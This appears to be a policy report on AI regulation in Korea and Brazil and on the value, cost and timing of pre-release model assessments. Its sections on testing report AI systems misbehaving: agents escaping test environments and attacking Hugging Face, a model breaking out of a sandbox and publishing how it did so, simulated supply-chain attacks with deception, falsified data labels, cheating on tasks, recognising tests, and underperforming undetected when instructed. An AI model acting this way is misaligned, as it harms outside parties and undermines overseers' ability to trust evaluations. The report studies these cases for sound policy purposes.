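South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Framework Act in December 2024. The government promulgated it in January 2025 and issued an enforcement decree in 2026. Schwab and colleagues found that the Act and decree together require "AI business operators" to assess and manage risk. This category includes both companies that develop general-purpose models and companies that build them into services. The decree sets a threshold based on training compute. The authorities can also designate systems, and the way a company uses a system may bring it within the rules.

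The Korean law names different risks from the EU's Code of Practice. The Korean list includes danger to critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, but the law doesn't mention weapons of mass destruction or loss of human control. A conscientious developer would probably still test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, since that would threaten public health, but the law doesn't explicitly require that test.

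The Framework Act also has no channel for reporting serious incidents. Korea's financial supervisor has asked banks and other financial companies to report AI incidents that might become systemic, but its guidelines are voluntary. In the summer of 2026, the government was consulting on a further notification for operators of high-performance AI above the compute threshold, which may fill part of this gap.

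Nobody on Schwab's team read Korean fluently, so the researchers used AI-assisted translation with further checks. This makes it less surprising that they contradict themselves on Article 30. The correct reading matters to Korean companies because it determines whether a developer must only manage its risks or must also have its model evaluated.

The broad term "AI business operators" creates much the same difficulty as Brazil's definition of a developer. A Korean firm that puts an American model into a customer service product is also an operator. It can assess its product but has little access to the model inside. The decree is too recent for anyone to have measured whether this has slowed Korean firms.

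### When the model comes from abroad

A government without a leading developer has to regulate models that foreign companies train abroad. It can't inspect the laboratory, and its strongest threat is to keep the model out of its own market, which works better for countries with larger markets. According to Diniz and Redondo, who cite OpenAI's figures, Brazil is the third-largest user of ChatGPT and has the second-largest number of developers using OpenAI's programming interface. Brazilians sent about 215 million messages a day in August 2026, up from 140 million a year earlier. OpenAI would accept considerable paperwork to keep those customers. It would have less reason to do so for Peru, and a small country that wrote its own unusual test might wait longer for new models.

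Suppose a Brazilian start-up uses an American model to check contracts in Portuguese. If a new version comes out every six months and a pre-release duty delays each one by three months in Brazil, the start-up is one version behind half the time. It doesn't fall further behind as long as the delay stays the same length.

Tamarindo would lose little business at home, because its rivals in Brazil would have to wait too. It would lose more abroad, to a competitor in Lisbon that already has the new model. Brazil would still lose something, because its law firms would go without a better contract checker for three months. If the developer withheld its models altogether, Tamarindo would fall further behind with each version and eventually need another supplier.

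A delay of three months is unlikely if Brazil asks for what the EU already requires, because the developer would already have done the tests and written the report for Europe and could send Brazil the same evidence. Schwab and colleagues cite two views of how such rules spread. Christoph argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere but give full documentation only to the markets that demand it. Iradukunda argues that the EU Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that customising models for each market would cost so much that the Code becomes a worldwide baseline for the companies that sign. On either view, copying the EU's requirements would add little to a developer's work.

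Repeating a foreign developer's tests would add little safety, because the developer would already have found most of what those tests can find. A country gets more from a test that nobody else runs, such as one that checks whether a model will help spread false claims in Portuguese about a Brazilian election. But new tests take time, so they are also the most likely to delay a release. It would make sense to accept foreign reports on weapons and hacking and run local tests only for a few local risks.

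Open-weight models complicate this. Tamarindo could download a Chinese model and run it on its own servers, and no Brazilian authority could stop the Chinese developer from publishing the weights. If Tamarindo then sold a general assistant built on that model, the bill might treat Tamarindo as the model's developer. The duty would then fall on a small Brazilian company that doesn't know how the model was trained, instead of the large foreign company that trained it. A rule meant for the world's strongest laboratories could therefore discourage local firms from using the cheapest alternative to those laboratories' models.

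### Local companies that build their own models

A local model-builder could win some customers while an American rival's launch is delayed, but the advantage probably wouldn't last, because those customers could switch back when the delay ended. Meanwhile, firms like Tamarindo, which outnumber model-builders in most countries, would have to use a weaker product.

A compute threshold exempts local developers while they are small. According to the estimates Schwab's team used, no developer based in the sampled jurisdictions, including South Korea, would have been covered in July 2026 at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

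The exemption may not last, because a local company could cross a fixed threshold while still far behind the leaders, as the EU Code's drafters warned. It would then have to build a testing team while trying to catch up, and a company near the threshold might train a slightly smaller model to stay under it. Raising the threshold as the frontier advances would avoid both problems, and a local developer would take on the duty only when its models became about as capable as those of the companies the rule was written for.

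### Testing without holding up the release

Several governments have chosen to study models without imposing requirements on their developers. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, including with uplift studies. It has no statutory mandate and tests only the models that companies choose to submit. It can publish its findings but can't order a company to change a model. Singapore publishes testing methods that companies may use. Neither approach can delay a release unless the developer agrees to wait.

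Japan imposes pre-release tests through government purchasing. A company that wants to sell generative AI to the government must pass tests before release and again after a major update. Companies that sell only to private customers do not have to follow this procedure. Most Japanese guidance is formally voluntary, but an expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues said that the companies it addresses understand it to mean "obey", so a count of binding laws probably understates how much Japanese firms have to do.

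Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues examine, thinks that middle powers should give up on constraining frontier developers and instead regulate how people use AI in their own countries. This avoids the problem of reaching developers abroad, because a government has authority over its own banks and hospitals. Financial supervisors in Korea, Britain, Israel and the United Arab Emirates have already issued guidance on AI that the firms they license have good reason to follow.

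However, rules on use put the work on local firms and require nothing of foreign developers. They are also badly suited to the most severe risks. A bank can test whether its assistant quotes the wrong interest rate, but it cannot find out whether the underlying model could help someone break into a power station.

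## What do assessments before release catch, and what do they miss?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted or withheld some of their most capable models because of tests before release. But Anthropic's first safety check missed rare, serious behaviour that appeared only once its staff were using the model, and OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company while OpenAI was still evaluating them. Assessments therefore have some value, but a law that requires them only before release would not prevent some of the worst dangers, which can arise during testing and internal use.

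### From a score to a judgement about harm

An evaluation gives a model tasks under controlled conditions and scores its performance. The score measures performance only on those tasks. To conclude that the model is dangerous, an assessor must also assume that an attacker could get similar performance from it, that a lack of such help was holding the attacker back, and that the safeguards would fail. A conclusion that the model is safe depends on the assumption that the testers came close to the best the model can do.

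Anthropic's biology tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April, show that a model can reach the threshold for notable capability in automated tests but not in a trial with people. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two automated virology tasks, above the company's threshold of 0.80. In the trial, biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The protocols written with Mythos contained an average of 4.3 errors, out of a possible 18, that would have ruined the procedure, compared with 6.6 for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic would have regarded fewer than 1.8 as notable.

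The same model therefore scored above the threshold on one test and well below it on another, though both tests measured much the same danger. Anthropic admitted that it is hard to be confident whether Mythos could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon, but it applied strong safeguards anyway. That is reasonable when the evidence is ambiguous, because blocking a few dangerous requests does little harm compared with underestimating the danger.

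### Three releases that testing changed

Mythos Preview's hacking results were much less ambiguous. It solved every challenge Anthropic tried from a standard hacking benchmark, on all ten attempts at each. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so very reliably, although the test left out some of the browser's normal defences. Outside testers found that Mythos could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than 10 hours, which no other model had done. The simulated network had no active defenders, and Mythos failed on a separate simulation of industrial equipment.

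Anthropic decided not to sell the model generally and offered it to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only. Its scaling policy, a set of voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, did not require this restriction. The formal review under that policy concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, but it covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and had no category for hacking. Open-ended testing identified the hacking risk.

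No law required the restriction either. The EU AI Act already required developers to reduce systemic risks, but it let them decide how, and the Commission could not yet enforce it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did have a category for hacking. A model reaches its "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for its unreleased model Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over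 cyber concerns.

OpenAI spent the next few weeks testing how dangerous Astra was. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a public benchmark of exploit writing. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, the testers built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed that summer. Astra did well on that too, and exploited two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and operating system, and it broke through both. On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first time it had given a model that rating.

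The company nevertheless released Astra two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first and that ordinary paying customers would follow within days. OpenAI kept the most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers. In its jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the extra safeguards might also slow or stop customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

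OpenAI shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, altogether. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company dropped a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Choosing customers carefully is less help with this problem than with criminal misuse, which was the developers' main worry about Mythos and Astra.

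In each case, the developer designed the main tests, interpreted the results and chose what to do. No regulator ordered the decision. This weakens the argument that leading companies need a legal duty to make them test, since Anthropic and OpenAI already do. It is much weaker evidence of how a company with weaker finances or a more relaxed attitude would behave, and a voluntary policy can change when a competitor gets ahead. The strongest case for a duty is that it would hold other developers to roughly what Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026, and stop those two from doing less in 2028.

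### What outside testers add

A developer's own testers tend to look for failures they have already thought of. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a new test by Britain's AI Security Institute, which depends on companies to let it test their models. The institute simulated a very difficult hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and watched whether Astra would attack anyone outside the exercise. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so no real system was at risk.

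Astra conducted supply-chain attacks, slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on, and deceived simulated developers to do it. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. This finding is useful to anyone who runs Astra, because clearer instructions are easy to write and made the behaviour much rarer, though they did not eliminate it.

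The institute's own report gave a worse rate, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). With OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had reached almost the opposite conclusion. It had built a test modelled on a July break-in by its agents, with a tempting target outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol pursued the target in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI therefore described Astra as its most aligned model to date. Both results can be true, because the company had spent the summer working on the failure that its test imitated, and a model that has learned to avoid one failure may still have others.

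This is the best argument for requiring external evaluators, but it holds only if they are given time and access. The institute could read Astra's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before acting. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had three days with the model and could see its reasoning on only two of them. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because it had found too many signs that Astra recognised the tests.

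### When the model recognises the test

Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned possibly being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum. Reading a model's reasoning does not reveal every case where it suspects a test. Anthropic used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, and found signs that Mythos Preview was treating the situation as a possible test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, usually without mentioning it.

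Models may behave better when they detect that they are being tested. Anthropic tried to measure this effect in an early version of Mythos by suppressing the internal signals linked to being tested. Misbehaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with harmful requests, but it stayed below the level of Opus 4.6. The tests had made the model look somewhat safer than it was, but had not concealed completely different behaviour. This method requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators ordinarily lack.

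The attacks the British institute saw in its simulation matter even if Astra realised that nothing there was real. The institute takes that possibility seriously and was still investigating it. It also points out that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted outside their limits. A model that misbehaves only when it believes it is in a simulation could therefore still do harm if it mistakes a real environment for a simulated one.

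A model may also deliberately underperform on an assessment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when instructed to, could do this without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI has not reported Astra doing so unprompted in its dangerous-capability tests. But a developer that wanted a low score could instruct its model to underperform, and a duty based on self-assessment relies on developers not doing this.

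Tests can also understate a model's ability for more ordinary reasons. In the simulated network attacks, Mythos kept improving up to the limit on how much text it could process, so a higher limit would probably have produced a higher score. In the tests of automated research, the testers had too little time to let it run many experiments. A determined criminal group can spend longer than the testers did.

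Tests also become less informative when a model does very well on them. Mythos exceeded the best human performance on all of Anthropic's automated research tasks, so those tasks could no longer show that it was below the danger level. Anthropic had to rely on surveys and the impressions of its staff, and acknowledged that its judgements were becoming more subjective. It still concluded that Mythos fell short of the threshold for automating AI research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. An official who had to approve that conclusion would have had very little to check.

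### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether good scores in biology translate into real harm. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to complete tasks that resemble the steps for making a harmless virus from its genetic sequence.

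The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Nobody taught either group how to do the work. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Experts and professional forecasters had predicted that about 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would succeed, but 4 people in the AI group (5.2%) and 5 in the internet group (6.6%) did.

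AI was some help with intermediate steps. In the AI group, 68.8% managed to grow the cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a gap slightly too small to rule out chance by the usual standard. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

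Models were already beating experts on benchmarks, so a regulator who had used those benchmarks to set a limit would have greatly overestimated how useful the models were to these beginners. This is the best evidence so far that an assessment can delay a model over a danger that doesn't exist. But not everyone the regulator fears is a beginner, and a trained biologist can spot a wrong sequence.

The trial cannot show that AI is useless to novices. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models it tested are also old, since Mythos Preview came out less than eight months after the last session. The trial was easier than a real attack in one respect, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and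 had a seat on its advisory board but no authority over the design.

Regulators should use this kind of study to decide how much weight to give benchmark scores, but they can hardly require one before each release. The laboratory work took eight weeks and the results appeared six months later, by which time the developers had replaced the models.

### Harm before anyone released anything

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was involved and that an unreleased model, which OpenAI has not named, played a key role. OpenAI later deactivated that model. The reporter Seetharaman writes that the company paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences.

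A duty to assess the unnamed model before putting it on the market would have made no difference, because it was never put on the market. The EU's rules mostly exempt models that are still in testing. The agents attacked during a safety evaluation, so the assessment itself failed. Anthropic's agents also broke into other organisations' systems during tests that summer.

Based on tests it ran after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented it. Even if that is right, it is not very reassuring, because evaluators often remove safeguards on purpose, as the EU's Code of Practice expects. A serious hacking evaluation encourages a capable model to attack, without much of what would normally stop it. Lawmakers who require rigorous tests should also require secure places to run them, or the requirement will add to the danger.

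### Checks while the model is still being built

Assessments before release are best at keeping dangerous abilities from the public. They matter most for open-weight models, and they also work well for hacking or weapons tools that a company can limit to vetted customers. They don't prevent theft of the weights before launch or control what the model does on the company's own computers, and they may miss behaviour too rare to show up in a test.

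Anthropic tried an earlier check with Mythos Preview. Before staff could use the model widely with tools, a small team tested it for 24 hours and could block that use. The team found no sign of hidden goals and approved it for that use on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards. In one behavioural test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a secured computer and find a way to message the researcher running the test. The model succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. Without being asked, it had also published details of how it did this on several obscure public websites.

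The 24-hour check missed such things partly because they were rare. Anthropic's monitors found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's responses. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, a team that examined 1,000 responses would have about a 90% chance of seeing no attempts, and would need to examine roughly 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At the same rate, a product that gave ten million responses would make about a thousand attempts.

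Only continuous monitoring works on that scale. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from training and found that in about 0.01% of training episodes the model got round network restrictions to download data that made its task easier. The company changed the training several times in response to bad behaviour, and reports that nearly all the serious incidents came from earlier versions. A test just before launch is unlikely to lead to such changes, because a developer with a finished model and a launch date will be reluctant to retrain it.

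OpenAI adopted similar controls, also voluntary, after their absence had harmed an outside company in the July attack. It now blocks wider internal use of Astra models until they pass an alignment test, restricts them for an initial period, and monitors everything they do with tools, including in training and evaluation. Its monitors can call in a person to stop the work.

A law could require such a check when a developer first gives a model tools and a way to reach the internet. That point is easier to identify than the point when a model becomes dangerous, and the check can be short. Anthropic's took a day, and the company has said it will repeat the check for future models. The law would also need to require monitoring afterwards, since the day's testing missed so much. But a regulator would have to rely on the developer to disclose when it gives a model this access. The rule would also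 affect research directly, whereas the EU's release duties mostly do not. Pausing training for two weeks delays research even if it doesn't delay a product.

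## How much time and money does an assessment take, and who bears it?

External evaluators usually get a few days to three weeks to test a leading model before its release. Most cost estimates for an assessment range from several hundred thousand dollars to a few million. Leading developers can easily afford that, though a delayed launch could cost them much more than the testing. Smaller companies have more reason to worry about the cost of testing itself, unless the law exempts them.

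### How long evaluators get

There is little public evidence on how long developers spend on their own tests, but more on how long outside evaluators get to test. The periods below come from a list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen. An AI model did the research and miclchen corrected some of it, so individual entries could be wrong. METR and SecureBio are private evaluators.

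| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

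The EU's Code of Practice gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks, and none of these evaluators had that long. Apollo Research, which also received Opus 4.6, decided not to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments would have taken too long. The table isn't a fair sample, because many developers don't disclose dates.

OpenAI gave testers six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but only days for newer models by April 2025, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, which summarises a Financial Times report. The Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

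Some developers claim to allow more time. In Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Google reports giving an evaluator three to five weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI reports more than five weeks with Grok 4. Neither company named its evaluators, so outsiders can't ask them to confirm this. By contrast, Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) says that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

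Almost all these evaluations were voluntary, so their length mainly reflects how long developers were willing to let outsiders test, not how long a good assessment takes. The stated periods can also overstate how much testing took place. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that evaluators often share a single connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limits.

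Results can also take a long time to interpret. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in half of its attempts, but the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR considered neither figure robust. An extra week with the model might not have helped much, because METR needed tasks on which the model couldn't cheat.

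### What the tests cost

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the best general price estimates in *Frontier AI Auditing*, though they stress that the figures are very uncertain. They estimate that a basic audit, in which the auditor largely accepts what the company says, takes from a few weeks to a few months and costs $300,000 to $600,000. An audit that relies mainly on direct evidence gathered over several months might cost $1 million or more. Continuous access with specialised technical checks could cost several million dollars a year, though the most thorough version isn't yet feasible. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that test models, so they probably know the prices but also have an interest in a market for audits.

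The only firm price for test material is for unknown software flaws, which a developer or evaluator may need to buy to test whether a model can exploit them. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At that price, twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before any testing began.

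OpenAI avoided this expense with Astra by using 20 flaws that others had just disclosed, but a test like that goes out of date once the next model has trained on the answers. One developer suggested to Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet, which would cost the developer less but be considerably worse for the owners of the software.

Studies with people are probably expensive too. If all 153 participants in the biology trial had attended every session, they would have spent almost 24,000 hours in the laboratory. At an assumed €25 an hour, their time would have cost about €600,000, not counting staff, equipment and materials.

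Estimates of the cost of complying with the AI Act vary a lot, largely because they measure different things. The most relevant is a forecast by The Future Society, a group that was lobbying for strict rules, in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It estimates the cost of complying with the European Parliament's 2023 draft, which was stricter than the alternatives then under negotiation. It assumes five extra staff working for three months on San Francisco salaries, plus outside evaluators, documentation and a quality management system. The total is about €820,000 for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26. The cost rises by about 70% while the computation rises a hundredfold, so most of it is fixed.

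The Future Society put this cost at 1.34% of total investment for the smaller model and 0.07% for the larger. But it counted as investment the purchase of chips and other hardware, which a developer can reuse for its next model. For GPT-4, it estimated a compliance cost of 0.22% on an investment of about €457 million. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites a much lower figure from the research group Epoch AI, $41 million for GPT-4's training run alone. Treating a euro as worth a dollar, the same compliance cost would be about 2.5% of that amount, which is still small but eleven times The Future Society's percentage.

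Opponents of the Act can quote much higher percentages. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats a 2021 estimate that compliance could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites the Commission's estimate that compliance adds 6% to 10% to the investment in a high-risk system. Germany's statistical office estimated roughly $600,000 to get a high-risk system started and another $100,000 a year, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. The Commission and the German office were estimating costs for products such as hiring tools, and the 17% estimate predates the Act's duties for models with systemic risk. None of these figures is much of a guide to the cost of testing a frontier model for weapons risks.

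The most useful estimate from a critic is in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*. Rinehart (2025) asked leading language models how long a developer would need to comply with the RAISE Act as it then stood, which was stricter than the amended version. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Language models are not a reliable source for this, since they have no experience of complying with regulations. But even the highest answer amounts to about one and a half full-time employees in the first year, a negligible expense for a company with a $100 million training run.

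### Who pays the evaluators

Donors and governments currently bear some of the cost of finding out whether private companies' products are dangerous. Google pays its external evaluators, according to the Future of Life Institute, but academics and non-profit organisations have done much of the other work. The Future Society warned that their charges do not reflect commercial rates. Taxpayers fund the government institutes in Britain and the United States.

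Making developers pay would be fairer, but it would give evaluators a reason to please them. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, and the auditor's objectivity suffered, according to Brundage and colleagues. Evaluators who don't charge developers are not fully independent either. The former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that evaluators have to stay on good terms with developers because developers choose whether to give them access. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, its contract gave OpenAI the right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, though METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

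A levy on developers above the threshold could solve much of this problem. Developers would still pay, but a public body would choose the evaluators, who could then report unfavorable results without losing their next contract.

### When testing holds up a release

The time that testers spend with a model is not the same as the release delay, because testing can overlap with other work:

*Release delay = assessment time − the part that runs alongside training and product work, but never less than zero.*

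Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessment takes six weeks and the developer can do four weeks of it while training finishes and engineers build the product. The assessment then delays release by two weeks. If the product needs another six weeks of work, the whole assessment overlaps with that work and there is no delay. If the developer doesn't start the assessment until the model and the product are both ready, the delay is six weeks.

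Developers can write tests, search for evaluators and try out early copies of the model before training ends. According to miclchen, outside testers had access to successive versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024 until late June. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May, so the last six weeks of testing did not delay the launch but also came too late to stop it. The Code of Practice lets developers reuse earlier results if they are still valid, which encourages an early start.

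Some of the work can't overlap with development, however. Late training can change a model's abilities, so somebody has to check the finished version and its safeguards. Apollo received a second version of Opus 4.6 two days after the first. If the tests find a serious problem, fixing it also takes time, though a careful developer would have fixed it anyway.

An authority can also delay a release when testing is largely finished. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, although its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) already described the model and its safeguards. OpenAI expected general release "in the coming weeks". Faster testing would not have shortened that wait much.

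### Seven weeks at the top

Two weeks can matter in AI, where the best model doesn't stay the best for long, even though some industries wait years for approval. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led this index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

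If a developer waits two weeks and its rivals don't, a model that would have led for seven weeks leads for five. A six-week delay would leave it one week. If every developer has to wait two weeks, each model arrives two weeks later but leads for just as long. How much a delay hurts a company's position therefore depends mostly on whether its rivals face the same rule, and the EU's duties apply to everyone who sells there.

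The seven-week figure also overstates how quickly companies lose out to competitors. Globaia counts 12 times that the record passed from one laboratory to another, over a period that starts earlier, which suggests that at least five of the 17 changes were a company replacing its own model. Business customers with a year's contract and software built around one model also don't switch every time the ranking changes. A lead on the index mainly helps a company attract new customers and attention.

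A company that isn't in the lead has less to lose from a delay. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A two-week delay would put them about four and a half months behind, which few customers would notice. Customers who choose such a model for its price, or to run it on their own computers, will make the same choice two weeks later.

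### When a late release slows research

A developer can keep using a model internally while customers wait for it. OpenAI's staff were using GPT-5 widely before outside evaluators had finished testing it, according to the Future of Life Institute. If the new model writes code or runs experiments, it can help build its successor during the wait. A company that allows this could launch a month late without losing any research time.

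Assessments can also delay a company's own researchers if the company holds back internal use until the assessment is done. xAI says it finished its external tests of Grok 4 before wide internal use, so the same assessment that delayed only customers at OpenAI could have delayed researchers at xAI. Waiting is safer, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's incidents in 2026 showed, but researchers lose more time.

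A late launch can also slow research by reducing revenue. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra €10 million a week (an invented figure). A two-week delay would hold back €20 million, several times the likely price of the tests. Some of that revenue would only be delayed, because some customers would subscribe later, but others would choose a rival. This would hardly affect the next training run at a company that can borrow or raise money easily, but a company with three months of cash left may have to cut its run or its staff.

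Investors may react to the delay itself. If a start-up misses a launch it promised them for June, they can't easily tell whether the cause is a careful assessment or a model that doesn't work. A public rule helps a little, because the start-up can point to a waiting period that applies to everyone.

Users also find faults that testers miss, and their requests show the developer what to improve. Delaying a release postpones this feedback, though a limited release to vetted customers provides some of it. Assessment can also compete with research for staff and computers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that developers must assign staff to oversee outside evaluators, and that few of those staff may know how to set up secure access. A laboratory with thousands of employees can spare them,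 but one with forty may have to take someone off fixing its training code to set up the evaluators' access.

### Not knowing what the rule requires

A developer can plan around a known delay. If it knows that an assessment will take six weeks, it can start four weeks before the product is ready and announce a launch date two weeks after. If it knows only that the assessment will take either six or ten weeks, depending on what the regulator wants, the same head start leaves a delay of two weeks or six. A developer that has to book advertising and computing capacity in advance will probably plan for the six-week delay. If the assessment then takes only six weeks, a model that everybody considers safe sits unused for four weeks because of the uncertainty, with no gain in safety.

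The Code of Practice asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues observe, doesn't say exactly what that means. It might mean letting evaluators put questions to the model and read its answers, which a developer can arrange in an afternoon. Or it might mean letting them examine the model's internal calculations and retrain it, which requires secure facilities and a lot of legal work because an evaluator could leak trade secrets or misuse an unprotected model. Charnock and colleagues propose three standard levels of access, with the deepest for models that make a big jump in capability.

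Rinehart treats the spread in his language models' answers as a sign that compliance costs are unpredictable. I don't find this convincing, because language models can disagree about a clear law. The federal testing framework in the United States is better evidence, because the White House has kept its metrics secret and developers can't prepare for a test without knowing what it measures.

Regulators can reduce this cost at little expense by publishing examples of assessments they consider adequate and setting a deadline for their own replies, without having to accept riskier models.

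### Do these duties protect the largest companies?

Critics often argue that safety duties help the companies they are supposed to restrain, because only large companies can afford them. The argument rests on a simple ratio:

*Burden ratio = fixed assessment cost ÷ training cost.*

The table below uses invented training costs and an assumed assessment cost of €3 million, whatever the size of the model. The last two columns show whether existing thresholds would probably cover the developer.

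| Training cost | Burden ratio | EU systemic-risk duties | California's main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| €500 million | 0.6% | Covered | Covered if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| €50 million | 6% | Probably covered | Probably exempt |
| €5 million | 60% | Probably exempt | Exempt |

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) guidance estimates that a training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations costs tens of millions of euros. The developer with a €5 million training budget is well below that and doesn't have to do a systemic-risk assessment. Critics' most alarming figure would apply only if every developer had to do one. The smallest would then pay a hundred times as much as the largest in proportion to its training budget, and would probably give up.

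According to *SB 53 FAQs*, a run at California's threshold, which is ten times the EU's, would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars. If cost is proportional to computation, a run at the EU's threshold would cost less than $10 million. The two estimates come from different dates and may count different things, but together they suggest that a developer spending €5 million could soon lose the exemption. The think tank interface estimates that the EU's threshold already covers about 33 models.

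The developer in the middle row has the strongest complaint. It is big enough for EU rules to cover it, pays ten times the leader's share, and might one day challenge Google. The Code's relief for smaller firms mainly concerns reporting and management, and doesn't excuse them from the tests. In The Future Society's forecast for a model at the EU threshold, documentation and quality management make up only about 37% of the cost, so relief limited to paperwork can't remove most of it.

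That forecast also covers only the work developers would have to add to their existing testing. OpenAI and Google already had teams for that testing, but a newcomer has to compete with them to recruit one.

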